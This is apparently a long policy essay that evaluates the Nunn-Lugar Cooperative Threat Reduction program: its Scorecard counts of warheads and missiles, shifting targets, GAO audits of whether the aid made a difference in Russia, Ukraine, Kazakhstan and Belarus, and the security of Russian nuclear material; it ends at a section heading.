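Warheads were harder to check. The "definition of terms" on the *Nunn-Lugar Scorecard* page of Senator Richard Lugar's website only spelled out four abbreviations and did not define "deactivated". The nearest thing to a definition is in a press release from his office, *Nunn-Lugar deactivated more than 300 nuclear warheads in 2004* (2005). It lists 312 deactivated warheads and describes the same 312 as removed from Russian missile systems. Nikitin and Woolf likewise write that the table showed weapons "no longer actively deployed". A deactivated warhead had therefore been removed from its missile but could still be intact in storage.

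The program had no means of counting dismantled warheads. Neither START I nor START II called for destroying warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Terrorism and Warhead Control in Russia* points out, so there were no treaty inspections of dismantlement. Russia also kept Americans out of many facilities in its weapons complex. Satellites can photograph open silos but not work done on warheads indoors.

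The text of START I, posted online by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, attributes a set number of warheads to each type of missile, so the treaty's warhead totals partly reflected a counting rule. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Nuclear Weapons Account Falls Short*, totals reached this way included "phantom" weapons that were not operational. The 2012 and 2013 Scorecards do not explain whether the Pentagon counted actual warheads or used the treaty's attributed numbers.

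Warheads often seem to have been removed years before the missiles were destroyed. In 2004 the program destroyed 41 SS-18 missiles, each able to carry ten warheads. Those missiles alone could have held 410, yet the total for deactivated warheads rose by only 312. Between a 2010 summary on Lugar's website, *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, and the last Scorecard, the number of intercontinental missiles destroyed rose by 135, but the number of warheads deactivated rose by only 17.

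The warhead total in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Scorecard* once fell, from 7,619 in June 2012 to 7,610 that October. A running total of completed work should never fall, so somebody must have corrected an error or changed the method, but the table has no note about it. Nine warheads make no difference to the overall picture, but the drop is a reason not to treat the last digit as exact.

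Russia did dismantle many warheads. About 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from Soviet-era warheads became fuel for American power plants through a separate purchase program, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Dismantle Bombs Not Treaties*. Around 2015, the Federation of American Scientists' *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time* estimated that perhaps 3,000 retired Russian warheads were still awaiting dismantlement. *Russian nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) put the number at about 1,150 in early 2025. Most of the warheads that the program helped remove have probably been dismantled, but the evidence for this comes from estimates of the Russian stockpile, since the Scorecard cannot show it.

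Many writers mistakenly reported that the program had destroyed warheads. Digges (2002), in an article for the environmental group Bellona, wrote that it had "dismantled or destroyed" more than 5,000. The Carnegie Endowment's *Year End Nuclear Progress Report* (2005) put the number destroyed at 6,760. Lugar's office encouraged the mistake, since the press release that correctly described warheads as removed from missiles also called the Scorecard an account of weapons "dismantled and destroyed". The Cato Institute had complained in the 1990s that the program's central purpose, destroying nuclear weapons, remained unfulfilled. If "weapons" meant warheads, no figure in the table was evidence against that complaint, because the table counted warheads removed from missiles.

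### How the targets moved

In the January 2013 edition of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Scorecard*, the program had destroyed 910 intercontinental missiles out of a target of 1,041. Four months later it had destroyed 16 more, but the target had risen by 247:

- January: 910 ÷ 1,041 = 87.4 percent
- May: 926 ÷ 1,288 = 71.9 percent

With the old target, the May figure would have been 89 percent. More missiles had been destroyed, but the program looked further from finished because the target had risen. The percentages for submarines and their missiles also fell, from 84.6 to 82.5 and from 95.3 to 92.9, although the numbers destroyed had not changed.

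In the same months the agency moved the target year from 2017 to 2018. At the program's rate of about 50 missiles a year, the extra year would account for only a small part of the 247-missile increase. The table includes no reason for the increase. Perhaps Russia had decided to retire more of its old missiles, which would be good news even though it lowered the program's score. The agreement that allowed the work in Russia expired 17 days after the date of this edition, so the new target had very little time to affect the work.

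In 2006 the Pentagon expected to have deactivated 9,029 warheads by 2012. By January 2013 the total was 7,613, more than 1,400 short. That month's Scorecard gave the total as 82.2 percent of a target for 2017, so readers could not see that an earlier deadline had passed. Russia may have kept some of the missiles in service longer than planners had assumed, which would not have been the fault of the program's managers. A public table listing the old targets next to the new ones would have let readers see the shortfall and ask about the reason for it.

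The target for train shipments changed the most. The 2006 plan called for 620 shipments by 2012, and the final total of 616 would have been 99 percent of that. The last Scorecard lists a target of 829, so the same total is 74.3 percent.

The White House review lists yearly targets for missiles and launchers. The targets for 2004 and 2005 match the results exactly, at 2,928 and 3,190. The review dates from 2006, so officials may have filled in those targets after the results were known.

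### What the rows measured

The rows for missiles, silos, launchers, bombers and submarines directly measure one objective Congress set for the program, which was to destroy weapons. Cutting up a bomber, for example, counts as a success without any further step. The chemical row is just as direct but covers only a small part of the stockpile. Its target of 5,476.6 tons is about a seventh of the declared stock. The National Academy of Sciences' *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012) gives about the same share for the one Russian depot where the program had helped build a destruction plant. The sealed test tunnels are also a finished physical result, but they limit future testing and do not remove any weapons.

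The number of deactivated warheads is a fairly direct measure of progress in preventing a launch, but it may be a poor measure of progress in preventing theft. Once a warhead is off its missile, nobody can launch it quickly at an American city. In 1991, however, Congress also feared that warheads would be stolen or sold. A warhead on a missile in a sealed silo is hard to steal, but once soldiers have moved it to a depot, the danger depends on the guards, fences and inventory records there. The number of deactivated warheads can therefore rise while the risk of theft rises, falls or stays the same.

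The storage-site row was supposed to cover that risk, but it records only an output, the installation of equipment. The fissile material outside warheads has no row. "24 of 24" also suggests more complete coverage than there was. The Pentagon's 24 sites don't include the 39 naval warhead sites, 25 sites on missile bases and nine others where the Energy Department improved security. The United States gave no help at operational sites, where Russia kept warheads for deployed forces.

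Train shipments are the purest measure of activity. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2014 describes about 48 trainloads carrying 1,000 to 1,500 warheads, or 21 to 31 per train. If that was typical, 616 trains made 13,000 to 19,000 warhead deliveries, far more than the 7,616 warheads the program deactivated. Some trains took warheads from a base to storage and others from storage to a dismantlement plant, so a single warhead could travel twice, and the trains may also have carried short-range warheads. A trip usually took warheads somewhere safer, but it also put them on a railway. *Controlling Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (Bunn, Wier and Holdren, 2003) cites Russian officials' confirmation of four cases in 2001 and 2002 in which Chechen terrorists had scouted warhead trains or storage sites.

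The laboratory row is the vaguest. The Pentagon counted laboratories "secured", while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's copy gave the same 2012 figures, 39 out of 62, for "biological monitoring stations built & equipped". These are different measures, since a building can have new equipment and poor security. The target also rose from 36 in the 2006 plan to 82 by 2013, and the final percentage is wrong. 47 of 82 is 57.3 percent, and the printed 58.5 would require 48. The row's weakness matters because biological work made up nearly 60 percent of the CTR budget request by fiscal 2016, while the elimination of strategic weapons, which most of the better rows measured, was down to $1.3 million.

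The White House review listed missiles eliminated, storage sites upgraded and disease-monitoring stations built under "long-term outcome". Among its counts of physical work, it listed only the purchase of railcars for warheads as an output, although the upgraded sites and the stations were also outputs by the usual definitions. The review rated the program "Effective" and gave it a score of 84 percent for results.

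### How Lugar used the figures

Lugar's January 2005 press release shows how he used the numbers politically. It described what each weapon could have done. The 41 SS-18s were "Satan" missiles that could each send ten warheads to American cities, and the 18 Backfire bombers scrapped in Ukraine could each have carried three nuclear cruise missiles. In the same release, Lugar said he planned to reintroduce a bill to remove the conditions Congress had placed on the aid, which had held up urgent projects, and another to extend the Nunn-Lugar model to conventional arms such as shoulder-fired missiles. He also quoted the 9/11 Commission's view that the program needed expansion and more resources.

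*History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, another page on Lugar's website, lists every row from 7,527 warheads to 20 biological monitoring stations, and adds at the end that, "perhaps most importantly," Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were free of nuclear weapons. His office later reused the passage with higher numbers. When Russia declined to renew the program in 2012, Lugar responded by citing the then-current total of 7,610 warheads, Bellona reported.

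The National Academies reprinted Lugar's December 2008 edition of the table as an appendix to a report. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an advocacy group that Nunn co-chaired, included the table in a brochure alongside praise from George W. Bush, Barack Obama and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. In the foreword to Harahan (2014), *With Courage and Persistence*, the agency's official history, Lugar and Nunn point out that the 7,600 deactivated warheads outnumbered the arsenals of France, Britain and China combined.

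Much of this appeal was deserved. Weapons that could have reached the United States were now scrap metal, inspectors could confirm it, and members of Congress could follow the argument without a physics degree or a security clearance. The table also helped supporters answer the charge that the money had vanished into Russia. Krepon wrote in *Nunn-Lugar, R.I.P*, a tribute to the program, that the usual numbers and accompanying photographs of visiting dignitaries failed to convey how unprecedented the work was. Still, the numbers and photographs were easier to put in a press release than a judgment about how secure Russia's warheads had become.

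### What the table left out

The 13,300 warheads in the first row are all strategic. Harahan puts the whole Soviet arsenal at about 27,000, so the row leaves out roughly half of it, including the scattered shorter-range weapons that worried Lugar most in 1991. The program helped guard some of these shorter-range weapons, because the storage sites it upgraded held both kinds, but the table doesn't show how many. Russia still had an estimated 1,477 shorter-range warheads in early 2025.

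The table also records only reductions, not the new missiles Russia has built. Russia has spent decades replacing its Soviet-era missiles, submarines and bombers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) describes that effort as in its late stages and puts the stockpile at about 4,400 warheads. The table doesn't separate the old missiles that Russia would have scrapped without American help from those it would have kept.

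The Scorecard also omits costs, though other sources allow a rough estimate. Nikitin and Woolf's figures for eliminating strategic arms add up to about $2.4 billion, nearly three quarters of it for Russia. The table lists 3,902 missiles, launchers, bombers and submarines, which makes the average about $620,000 each, though this counts a cruise missile the same as a submarine. Congress also appropriated around $840 million for the Pentagon's work on warhead storage, or $35 million for each of the 24 sites, some of it for upkeep. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2015) lists the weapons destroyed alongside the whole program's $8.79 billion, but dividing that total by the number of weapons would include spending on laboratories and chemical plants. A member of Congress with only the Scorecard could not have judged whether to spend the next $35 million on another storage site or on eliminating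 some 50 more missiles and launchers.

The largest omission is an estimate of how much the danger had shrunk. Lugar and Nunn acknowledged in the 2014 foreword that "it is impossible to determine what tragedies may have been avoided." In 2003 they had introduced a study by Bunn and colleagues that compared the work done with the size of the whole problem. It found, for instance, that 37 percent of Russia's vulnerable nuclear material had received at least quick security improvements. Lugar and Nunn concluded that in "virtually every category", "we're not even halfway to safety".

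## Would the missiles have been dismantled without American aid?

The Scorecard credits the program with destroying 926 intercontinental missiles, including an unknown number that their owners would have scrapped anyway. In October 1994, when the program was less than three years old, the General Accounting Office (renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004) published an audit that tried to assess where the aid was likely to make a difference. The audit found that the aid appeared crucial in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, but that Russia could meet its treaty obligations without it.

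### The 1994 audit

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) is the unclassified version of a review requested by Earl Hutto and John Kasich, the senior Democrat and Republican on a House military subcommittee. From October 1993 to July 1994, the auditors examined how quickly the Pentagon was starting projects and committing money, how well it planned, what effect the aid was likely to have, and how much of the aid went to purposes that Congress had not made a priority, chiefly the conversion of arms factories. They met officials from the Energy and State Departments, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), and collected spending figures from several Pentagon offices. Much of their evidence about Russia's progress came from Russian officials.

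By June 1994 the Pentagon planned to commit $969 million to 36 projects but had paid out only about $50 million, almost none of it for dismantling missiles. The auditors therefore had few results to measure and were forecasting the effect of planned aid.

The table lists their judgments alongside the funding for eliminating missiles, missile launchers and bombers. The 2003 figures come from a later edition of Woolf's report.

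| Country | Planned by June 1994 ($ millions) | Paid by June 1994 ($ millions) | Paid by May 2003 ($ millions) | GAO's view in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 130 | 0.06 | 686 | Could meet START I without aid |
| Ukraine | 185 | 0.03 | 447 | Aid appeared crucial |
| Kazakhstan | 70 | 0 | 59 | Aid appeared crucial |
| Belarus | 6 | 0 | 3 | Was returning its missiles to Russia |

Russia, which had by far the most weapons, received 57 percent of the money spent by 2003, but the auditors had found the case for aid weakest there.

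The auditors' reasoning about Russia began with START I, which gave the former Soviet states seven years from its entry into force to reduce their arsenals to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. Those states still had to eliminate about 530 delivery vehicles. If Ukraine and Kazakhstan destroyed theirs and Belarus returned its missiles to Russia, Russia would have to eliminate only about 200. The auditors' May draft had put the total at over 900 and Russia's share at nearly 600, so even the size of the remaining task was uncertain.

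Russia had also been dismantling delivery systems under arms control treaties for decades without American help. Its officials said they had eliminated more than 400 launchers in the past four years, had already reached the treaty's three-year limits and were nearly halfway to the seven-year limits. At that pace Russia would finish in five years. The Pentagon planned to send cranes, bulldozers, plasma cutters and similar equipment, but program officials acknowledged that Russia already owned such things. GAO concluded that program officials' earlier claims that Russia could not comply without aid "appear to have been overstated".

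The case for American aid was even weaker for warheads, because Russia had refused help dismantling them. Russian officials reported dismantling 2,000 to 3,000 a year. The auditors calculated that at the higher rate, Russia could eliminate as many as 24,000 of an estimated 30,000 warheads by 2001. That forecast was probably too optimistic, since in 1997 the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* put the rate at 1,000 to 2,000 a year.

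Aid could still have helped indirectly. Some officials at Russia's atomic energy ministry said they would run out of room for the material from dismantled warheads and wanted American help with a storage facility that might cost $315 million. American agencies could not confirm the shortage, and some believed the Russian Defense Ministry had enough space at its own sites. Even the armored blankets, one of the program's first deliveries, began to arrive only after Russia had finished withdrawing shorter-range warheads from the other republics.

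START I is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for what Russia would have done on its own. A government may miss a treaty deadline or beat it. The State Department also pointed out that American aid would help destroy items the treaty did not cover, such as the missiles themselves. Russia could meet the treaty's limits by destroying a silo and keeping the missile in storage, so its progress under START I was weak evidence that it would have cut up the missile too.

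### The Pentagon's reply

In its written response of August 25, 1994, reprinted in Appendix III of the audit, the Pentagon agreed that Russia neither wanted nor needed help dismantling warheads, but it disagreed about missiles. It argued that Russia could have met START I alone if the Soviet Union had stayed together, but that the breakup had stranded equipment, materials and personnel in the other republics. The Pentagon said American experts had made the Russians justify each item they asked for. It said the equipment was "not sophisticated or unique" but would clear bottlenecks, especially at the shipyards that scrapped missile submarines. According to the response, the Russians had also shown how the aid would let them destroy more weapons in the next two to three years than they had planned.

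GAO replied that the Pentagon had supplied a Russian schedule that assumed American aid but "could not provide any baseline data". Without a schedule that assumed no aid, the auditors could not tell how much time the aid would save. They accepted that it might make the work more efficient, but noted that program officials had recently conceded that Russia did not need it to meet START I.

The draft audit had suggested that Congress withhold the next year's money for this work until officials could document how much the aid would speed it up. The auditors dropped the suggestion once officials stopped claiming that Russia needed help to comply. But officials now justified the aid as a way to speed up the work, so the missing documentation mattered more than before.

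The State Department thought the demand for evidence was misguided. It wrote that any casual observer could see that useful equipment would speed up the work, but that measuring the gain would be very difficult and would distract the people running the program. A rough comparison should have been possible, even if nobody could have calculated the effect of each crane. The Pentagon's reply mentions what the Russians had "previously planned", which implies that they had an earlier schedule to compare against.

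ACDA objected that the program's purpose had never been to enable Russia to comply with START I, only to help it do so faster. *The Nunn-Lugar program*, published in *Arms Control Today* in 1995, gives a similar account of the law's origins and lists faster implementation of existing agreements among its original aims. On this view, Russia's ability to comply alone did not count against the program, but supporters still needed to show how much faster Russia was moving with American aid.

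For the follow-up audit, *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), GAO's auditors visited projects in Russia and Ukraine. The Pentagon told them that the program had contributed to the elimination of about 630 launchers and bombers since the Soviet collapse. But Russia had eliminated more than 400 launchers and bombers by July 1994, and the first American dismantling equipment did not arrive there until September. If all of those were among the 630, the equipment could have helped destroy at most about 230. The maximum would be somewhat higher if some of the 400 were eliminated before the collapse, which is possible because the 1994 audit counted them over four years.

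The Pentagon also said that Russia was "today" cutting up bombers with American guillotine shears, but Russia had not yet used the shears on any bombers. When the auditors asked how many weapons the aid had helped eliminate, officials said it might be impossible to know. By April 1995 Russia had met its START I limit on delivery vehicles, though only about 40 percent of the American equipment had arrived as of that spring.

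Still, the auditors found better evidence of need in Russia than they had the year before. Russian officials told them that the worst bottleneck was rocket fuel. Trouble moving and disposing of it had stopped the dismantling of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan for three months, and Russia had never had to dispose of large amounts of solid fuel. The United States was supplying equipment to transport and store the liquid fuel safely. Russia might have solved part of this problem itself, since it later used liquid fuel from the missiles in its space program.

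The best-known estimate of the time saved is two years. In 1995 the Pentagon expected aid to help Russia meet START I and its successor, START II, by 2001, "2 years ahead of schedule". It was comparing that date with the 2003 deadline in START II, which never took effect, and not with when Russia would have finished alone. By 1997 the Arms Control Association was crediting the aid with speeding up compliance with START I by as much as two years. That is hard to reconcile with Russia's progress on delivery vehicles, since it had met START I's limit on them with less than half of the equipment in hand, although it still had warheads to remove.

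### Ukraine's decision to disarm

Ukraine promised in 1992 to give up its nuclear weapons but then began to have doubts. It wanted help with the cost of dismantling them, payment for the uranium in the warheads, and promises about its security. That November it asked the United States for money, and the outgoing Bush administration offered $175 million. Ukraine still took nearly a year to sign the agreement on dismantling its missiles, which delayed the first $135 million of aid, and in September 1993 its talks with Russia appeared to break down. A participant recalled in the foreign policy journal *Russia in Global Affairs* that the negotiations took more than two years.

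The United States then joined the talks. Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* describes the bargain that the three presidents signed in Moscow in January 1994. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia for elimination in return for security assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain, compensation for the uranium, and American help with dismantling its missiles, silos and bombers. The compensation came largely as fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power plants, which Russia could make by diluting highly enriched uranium. Brookings' summary of the study adds that the deal removed a major obstacle to normal relations with the West. Ukraine joined the Nonproliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1994.

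American officials were sure that the aid had been decisive. In its comments on the 1994 audit, ACDA called Ukraine's willingness to sign "a direct result" of the assistance provided and promised. The State Department considered the promise of more aid crucial to the deal and complained that the auditors had relegated the subject to a footnote. It also argued that the aid had given the United States "a seat at the table", with access to senior leaders who might otherwise have attended only to their failing economies. GAO did not dispute these claims but said that checking them was beyond the scope of its review, so the audit left the program's most important claimed success unexamined.

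Money alone seems not to have been enough, because Ukraine had an American aid offer for more than a year before it agreed to the full package of money, assurances and reactor fuel. Without the money, Ukraine might have accepted the assurances and fuel and found a cheaper way to disable its missiles, or its parliament might have objected to the cost. The prospect of aid may even have given Kyiv a reason to hold out for better terms. Nobody can calculate how much the aid contributed, because there was only one negotiation and it involved several inducements at once.

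The aid's practical contribution is clearer. Ukraine had 176 missiles in silos but lacked Russia's equipment and experience for dismantling them, and the United States planned to cover more than 70 percent of the estimated cost. At Ukraine's emergency request, the Pentagon sent cranes, all-terrain vehicles, batteries, gasoline and diesel, which Ukraine used to help return warheads to Russia. Ukraine said about 700 warheads, 40 percent of the total, had left by April 1995. Ukrainian law also required housing for discharged officers, and the program planned to provide 428 homes.

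Ukrainian officials told GAO in 1995 that dismantling could not continue without American help. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but GAO's auditors had seen the work and agreed that progress appeared to depend on the aid.

### Kazakhstan and Belarus

Kazakhstan is a clearer test of whether the money spent made a difference. All the warheads there had gone to Russia by April 1995. As of May 8, the program had provided less than $50,000 for dismantling in Kazakhstan, so the money could not have paid for the removal. Any influence aid had on the decision must have come from the promise of it. Woolf writes that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus all worried about the cost of disarming, then approved START I and joined the Nonproliferation Treaty after the Clinton administration promised to help. The State Department claimed a smaller effect on Kazakhstan than on Ukraine.

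The later spending in Kazakhstan went toward destroying the more than 100 empty SS-18 silos, which the auditors thought the country needed technical help to do. This was useful, but the silos were already much less dangerous because the country no longer had warheads or missiles.

Belarus disarmed with even less dismantling aid. Russia had withdrawn more than 45 SS-25 missiles from there by mid-1995, before any such aid arrived. This is limited evidence that Ukraine and Kazakhstan would have disarmed without it too, because Belarus differed in two ways. The Pentagon had planned about $69 million for other projects there, including cleaning up missile bases, and the missiles were mobile, so Russian crews could take them home without destroying any silos.

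### Did the aid pay for new weapons?

Wallop had warned in 1991 that paying to dismantle old Soviet weapons would free money for new ones. In 1996 the Cato Institute similarly argued that the program had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed resources for modernization and the war in Chechnya, which Russia had invaded in December 1994. Cato wanted Congress to end the funding, and thought it might be a blessing that the program had accomplished so little.

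Members of Congress made the same argument. In the debate over the 1997 budget, Representative Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, said that "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money". Donald Rumsfeld appeared to share the concern at his confirmation as defense secretary in 2001, when he said that Russia should not ask for more dismantling aid while building new weapons.

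Supporters replied that Russia received equipment and services, not cash. This made it harder for officials to steal the aid or spend it on something else, but it did not settle whether the aid freed Russian money for other uses. An American crane would save Russia the price of a crane only if Russia would otherwise have bought one.

Whether the aid freed Russian money and whether it destroyed extra missiles both depend on what Russia would have done without it. If Russia would have dismantled the missiles anyway, the aid freed money in its budget but added few missiles to the total destroyed. If Russia would have left them alone, the aid added many and freed almost no money. Supporters cannot consistently credit the aid with speeding up work that Russia would have paid for and also claim that it saved Russia nothing. The most that critics can blame the program for freeing is what Russia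 would have spent, which was probably less than the aid cost because American contractors were expensive.

By June 1994 the program had paid out about $46 million for all its projects in Russia. The largest amounts went to making railcars safer, designing the storage facility and supplying equipment for nuclear accidents, and Russia might not have bought much of this itself. By March 1995, three months into the war in Chechnya, American-funded dismantling work in Russia was worth $56 million. Even if Russia had saved the full amount, the savings probably did not determine whether it could fight there. The fungibility argument became more serious later, as spending on eliminating Russian strategic arms approached $700 million.

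Supporters also replied that if Russia had to choose, it would spend its own money on new missiles and leave the old ones in place. Woolf also reports that the Clinton administration saw the new single-warhead SS-27 as an improvement from the American standpoint. The United States had long wanted Russia to replace its large missiles with single-warhead ones, because a missile with many warheads is a better weapon for a first strike and a more tempting target for one. So some of the modernization that alarmed Cato was consistent with American policy.

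Russia's progress under START I makes it harder to believe that it would have left its old missiles in place without American aid. The claim is more plausible for the missiles themselves and for solid fuel, where the treaty required less and the work was unfamiliar. Congress wanted some protection against paying for what Russia could afford, so for fiscal 1998 it barred spending on eliminations under START II until the secretary of defense certified that Russia had agreed to share the costs.

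### The 1998 crisis

In August 1998 Russia devalued the ruble and defaulted on much of its debt. GAO's 1994 forecast had assumed that Russia would keep dismantling at its recent pace, but a government in default might not have been able to keep up that pace.

Money had been short well before the crash. In 1994 the Pentagon complained that Russia was not paying its designers for the storage facility. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, later recalled that the program was crucial when the former Soviet states faced "a severe lack of funding" for eliminating weapons. But Dvorkin (2015), in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, writes that only missiles nearing the end of their extended service lives were destroyed. He was rejecting the accusation that the United States had used the program to disarm Russia, so he had a reason to stress the missiles' age. If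 he is right, most of them would soon have left service anyway, and the aid mainly affected whether they were then dismantled.

A Senate speech in the Congressional Record (1998), delivered five months before the crash, cites an article predicting that economic weakness would push Russia's operational warheads below START II levels even without an agreement. A country that can't afford to maintain its missiles will retire them, but it may also be unable to pay for destroying them safely. Some Russian politicians evidently took that possibility seriously. The following winter, the PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest №9 1998* (1998), from a Moscow research institute, described a draft law on START II that would let Russia withdraw if "extraordinary events of economic or technical origin" made compliance impossible.

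The crisis probably made American aid more important for destroying missiles after 1998. But Russia had met the START I limit on delivery vehicles three years earlier, so the crisis could not have affected whether it needed aid to do so. American officials seem to have been more worried about nuclear material and weapons scientists than about missiles. The Clinton administration responded to the crisis by seeking more money to protect the material and employ the scientists. In March 1999, the Carnegie Endowment warned about unpaid guards and power cuts at nuclear sites.

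### How to discount a count

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing baseline. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a program reports 500 destroyed missiles, and an evaluator estimates that 80 percent of them would have been destroyed during the same period without aid. The program gets credit for the rest:

500 × (1 − 0.80) = 100 additional missiles

If the true share were 90 percent, the credit would fall to 50. A modest disagreement about what Russia would have done can therefore halve the credit, even if everyone accepts the original count.

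This method does not count the benefit of dismantling missiles sooner. Suppose that, of the 400 missiles that would have been dismantled anyway, 100 were dismantled two years earlier because of the aid. The world then had 100 fewer missiles for two years, or 200 missile-years. To count the missiles dismantled only because of the aid in missile-years too, the evaluator must also estimate how long they would have remained usable, for example ten years.

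| What would have happened without aid (invented numbers) | Missiles | Years gained per missile | Missile-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed at the same time | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroyed two years later | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Kept and usable for ten more years | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 500 | | 1,200 |

Most of the total comes from the last group, so the result depends heavily on the assumed service life of those missiles. If they had only three years of service left, they would contribute 300 missile-years and the total would drop to 500. Dvorkin's remark about aging missiles suggests that a short remaining life is the better assumption for Russia.

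The effect of aid to Ukraine has to be calculated differently because Ukraine made one decision about its whole arsenal. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, and aid raises the chance that it will give them up from 70 to 80 percent. The expected effect is 0.10 × 1,000, or 100 warheads. A small change in the odds of a political decision can therefore matter as much as years of cutting up missiles. The State Department and ACDA asserted that aid had changed the odds in Ukraine, but neither estimated by how much.

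## Did better security prevent nuclear theft?

The effect of guarding uranium and plutonium depends on what thieves would have done otherwise, and there is much less evidence about them than about what governments would have done without dismantling aid. Russia had about 600 tons of weapons-usable material, most of the Soviet stock, in hundreds of buildings. As little as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium could make a bomb, according to GAO, so a thief would need only about 0.004 percent of Russia's stock. The Energy Department's material protection program, which grew quickly from 1995, aimed to stop theft at the buildings where the material was kept.

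### How the program protected a building

Specialists first looked for the routes someone could use to take material from a site, then designed protection for all of them. In outlining the American program's design principles, Bieniawski (2022) calls for several layers of security, so that one failed component does not leave the material exposed. Protection should also be strongest where the material is most attractive to a thief.

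The table lists the main components of such a system and the failure each one addresses. The components come from *Proliferation Concerns* (1997) by the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that carries out studies for the government.

| Component | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Sensors, cameras and alarms | An intruder gets in unnoticed |
| Barriers, locks and vaults | An intruder finishes before guards arrive |
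| Guards with working radios | An alarm goes off and nobody comes |
| Badges, identity checks and detectors at exits | An employee enters the wrong room or carries material out |
| Seals, barcodes and surveillance of containers | Someone opens or swaps a container between inventories |
| Measurements, records and inventories | Material disappears and the books still balance |

Alarms, barriers and guards work only in combination. Suppose that after setting off an alarm, thieves need six minutes to empty a vault and leave, and the guards need ten minutes to arrive. A stronger door that delayed the thieves by another five minutes would let the guards catch them. Without an alarm, the same door would only slow the theft.

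Exit detectors are meant to catch theft by people authorized to be inside. Highly enriched uranium gives off weak radiation that a thief can easily shield, so sites also use metal detectors, which can pick up the shielding.

If other security measures fail, an inventory can still reveal a theft. Staff weigh and analyze the material, compare the results with the records and investigate any gap. But measurement errors can hide missing material. If a plant processes five tons of uranium a year and its measurements are off by half a percent, 25 kilograms could go missing unnoticed.

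The program usually made quick fixes first, such as bricking up windows, strengthening doors, adding locks and seals, and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled the material. Electronic sensors, central alarm stations and computerized accounts came later. The National Research Council supported this order because modest improvements at many sites might matter more than large investments at a few. A thief can choose the weakest site, so perfecting security at one building does little good if the next is poorly protected. *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995* (Ewell 1998) describes sites that went from a rusty padlock on an old gate to vaults, video monitors and alarms.

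Insiders were the main worry because they could get past most barriers without breaking anything. The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan’s Nuclear Facilities and Materials* points out that they have passes, know the routines, and have their colleagues' trust. Russian insiders also needed money. PBS reported that some nuclear workers were living worse than ordinary factory workers. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, reviewed ten cases from 1992 to 1995 and found that in most of them an employee in severe financial trouble had stolen the material alone.

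The two-person rule can stop an employee acting alone, but not two who conspire, and no equipment protects a site well against its own managers. At Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the Urals, a factory director had his staff falsify customs papers for shipments of radioactive iridium to Britain. Ewell writes that the exports went on for at least two years before inspectors in St. Petersburg noticed that the radiation level did not match the paperwork. Iridium cannot fuel a bomb, but highly enriched uranium can, and it would have been harder to detect because it is less radioactive.

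### Tons, speed and sustainability

The Energy Department's main measure was always how much material was in secure Russian facilities, according to the National Academy of Sciences. Its second was the speed of the work, and it later added a third, whether the improvements would last.

In 1996 the department estimated that tons of nuclear material in the former Soviet Union were protected to international standards, tens of tons were partly protected, and hundreds of tons still needed protection. By February 2001 it had improved security for 32 percent of Russia's material, or roughly 190 tons. GAO reported that the work was complete in 73 of 125 buildings (58 percent) at civilian and naval fuel sites. The program had reached a smaller share of the material because Russia had refused access to 73 percent of the buildings with such material in its weapons complex.

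Tonnage is a poor guide to the risk of theft. If a weapons plant holds 50 tons of highly enriched uranium and a research institute holds 100 kilograms, either could supply a bomb, but securing the plant adds 500 times as much to the total. The best-documented thefts of the early 1990s came from research institutes, a fuel plant and naval stores, where the Americans had relatively good access. The work at those sites may therefore have reduced the danger by more than 32 percent, or by less if the remaining buildings were especially weak. The National Research Council noted that the agencies knew the measure did not show how serious the remaining weaknesses were.

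The program expanded fast. Ewell counts nine sites with cooperation agreements in 1994, 19 in 1995 and 53 across eight countries in 1998, while the annual budget rose from $11 million to $137 million. The department planned to finish the initial improvements everywhere by 2002, but Russia's economic decline, installation delays and a better understanding of the problem disrupted that schedule. Judging the program by speed gave managers a reason to start with the sites that were easy to enter, which were not necessarily the ones most at risk.

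For the third measure, the department usually looked at how much money Russia committed and how many Russian specialists attended American-organized training. In 1995 it had assumed that Russia would pay to run the new equipment. Russian officials soon said they could not, and by 2001 the department planned to spend $171 million on warranties, operating procedures and training. Course attendance was weak evidence that a site would maintain its equipment, since a trained specialist might leave or have no spare parts.

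A building could count as secured and still have poor protection. In 2006 the National Academies listed continuing weaknesses at Russian sites:

- guards with inadequate communications;
- accounts that could not show when or where a loss had happened;
- poor measurement of scrap and waste;
- outdated seals on containers.

Any of these could undo the benefit of a new fence. Some sites had also kept stocks "off the books", and even a flawless inventory of the recorded material would not reveal theft from those stocks.

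When Americans did not have full access to check the work, they accepted photographs and videotapes from before and after the installation, a visit by one team member, or a written certificate from the site's director. Photographs could show that a camera had been installed, but not whether anyone was watching the screen. After the 1998 financial crisis, the Energy Department bought winter clothes and heaters for Russian guards. Nobody could have learned of that need from the tonnage figures.

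### Three thefts

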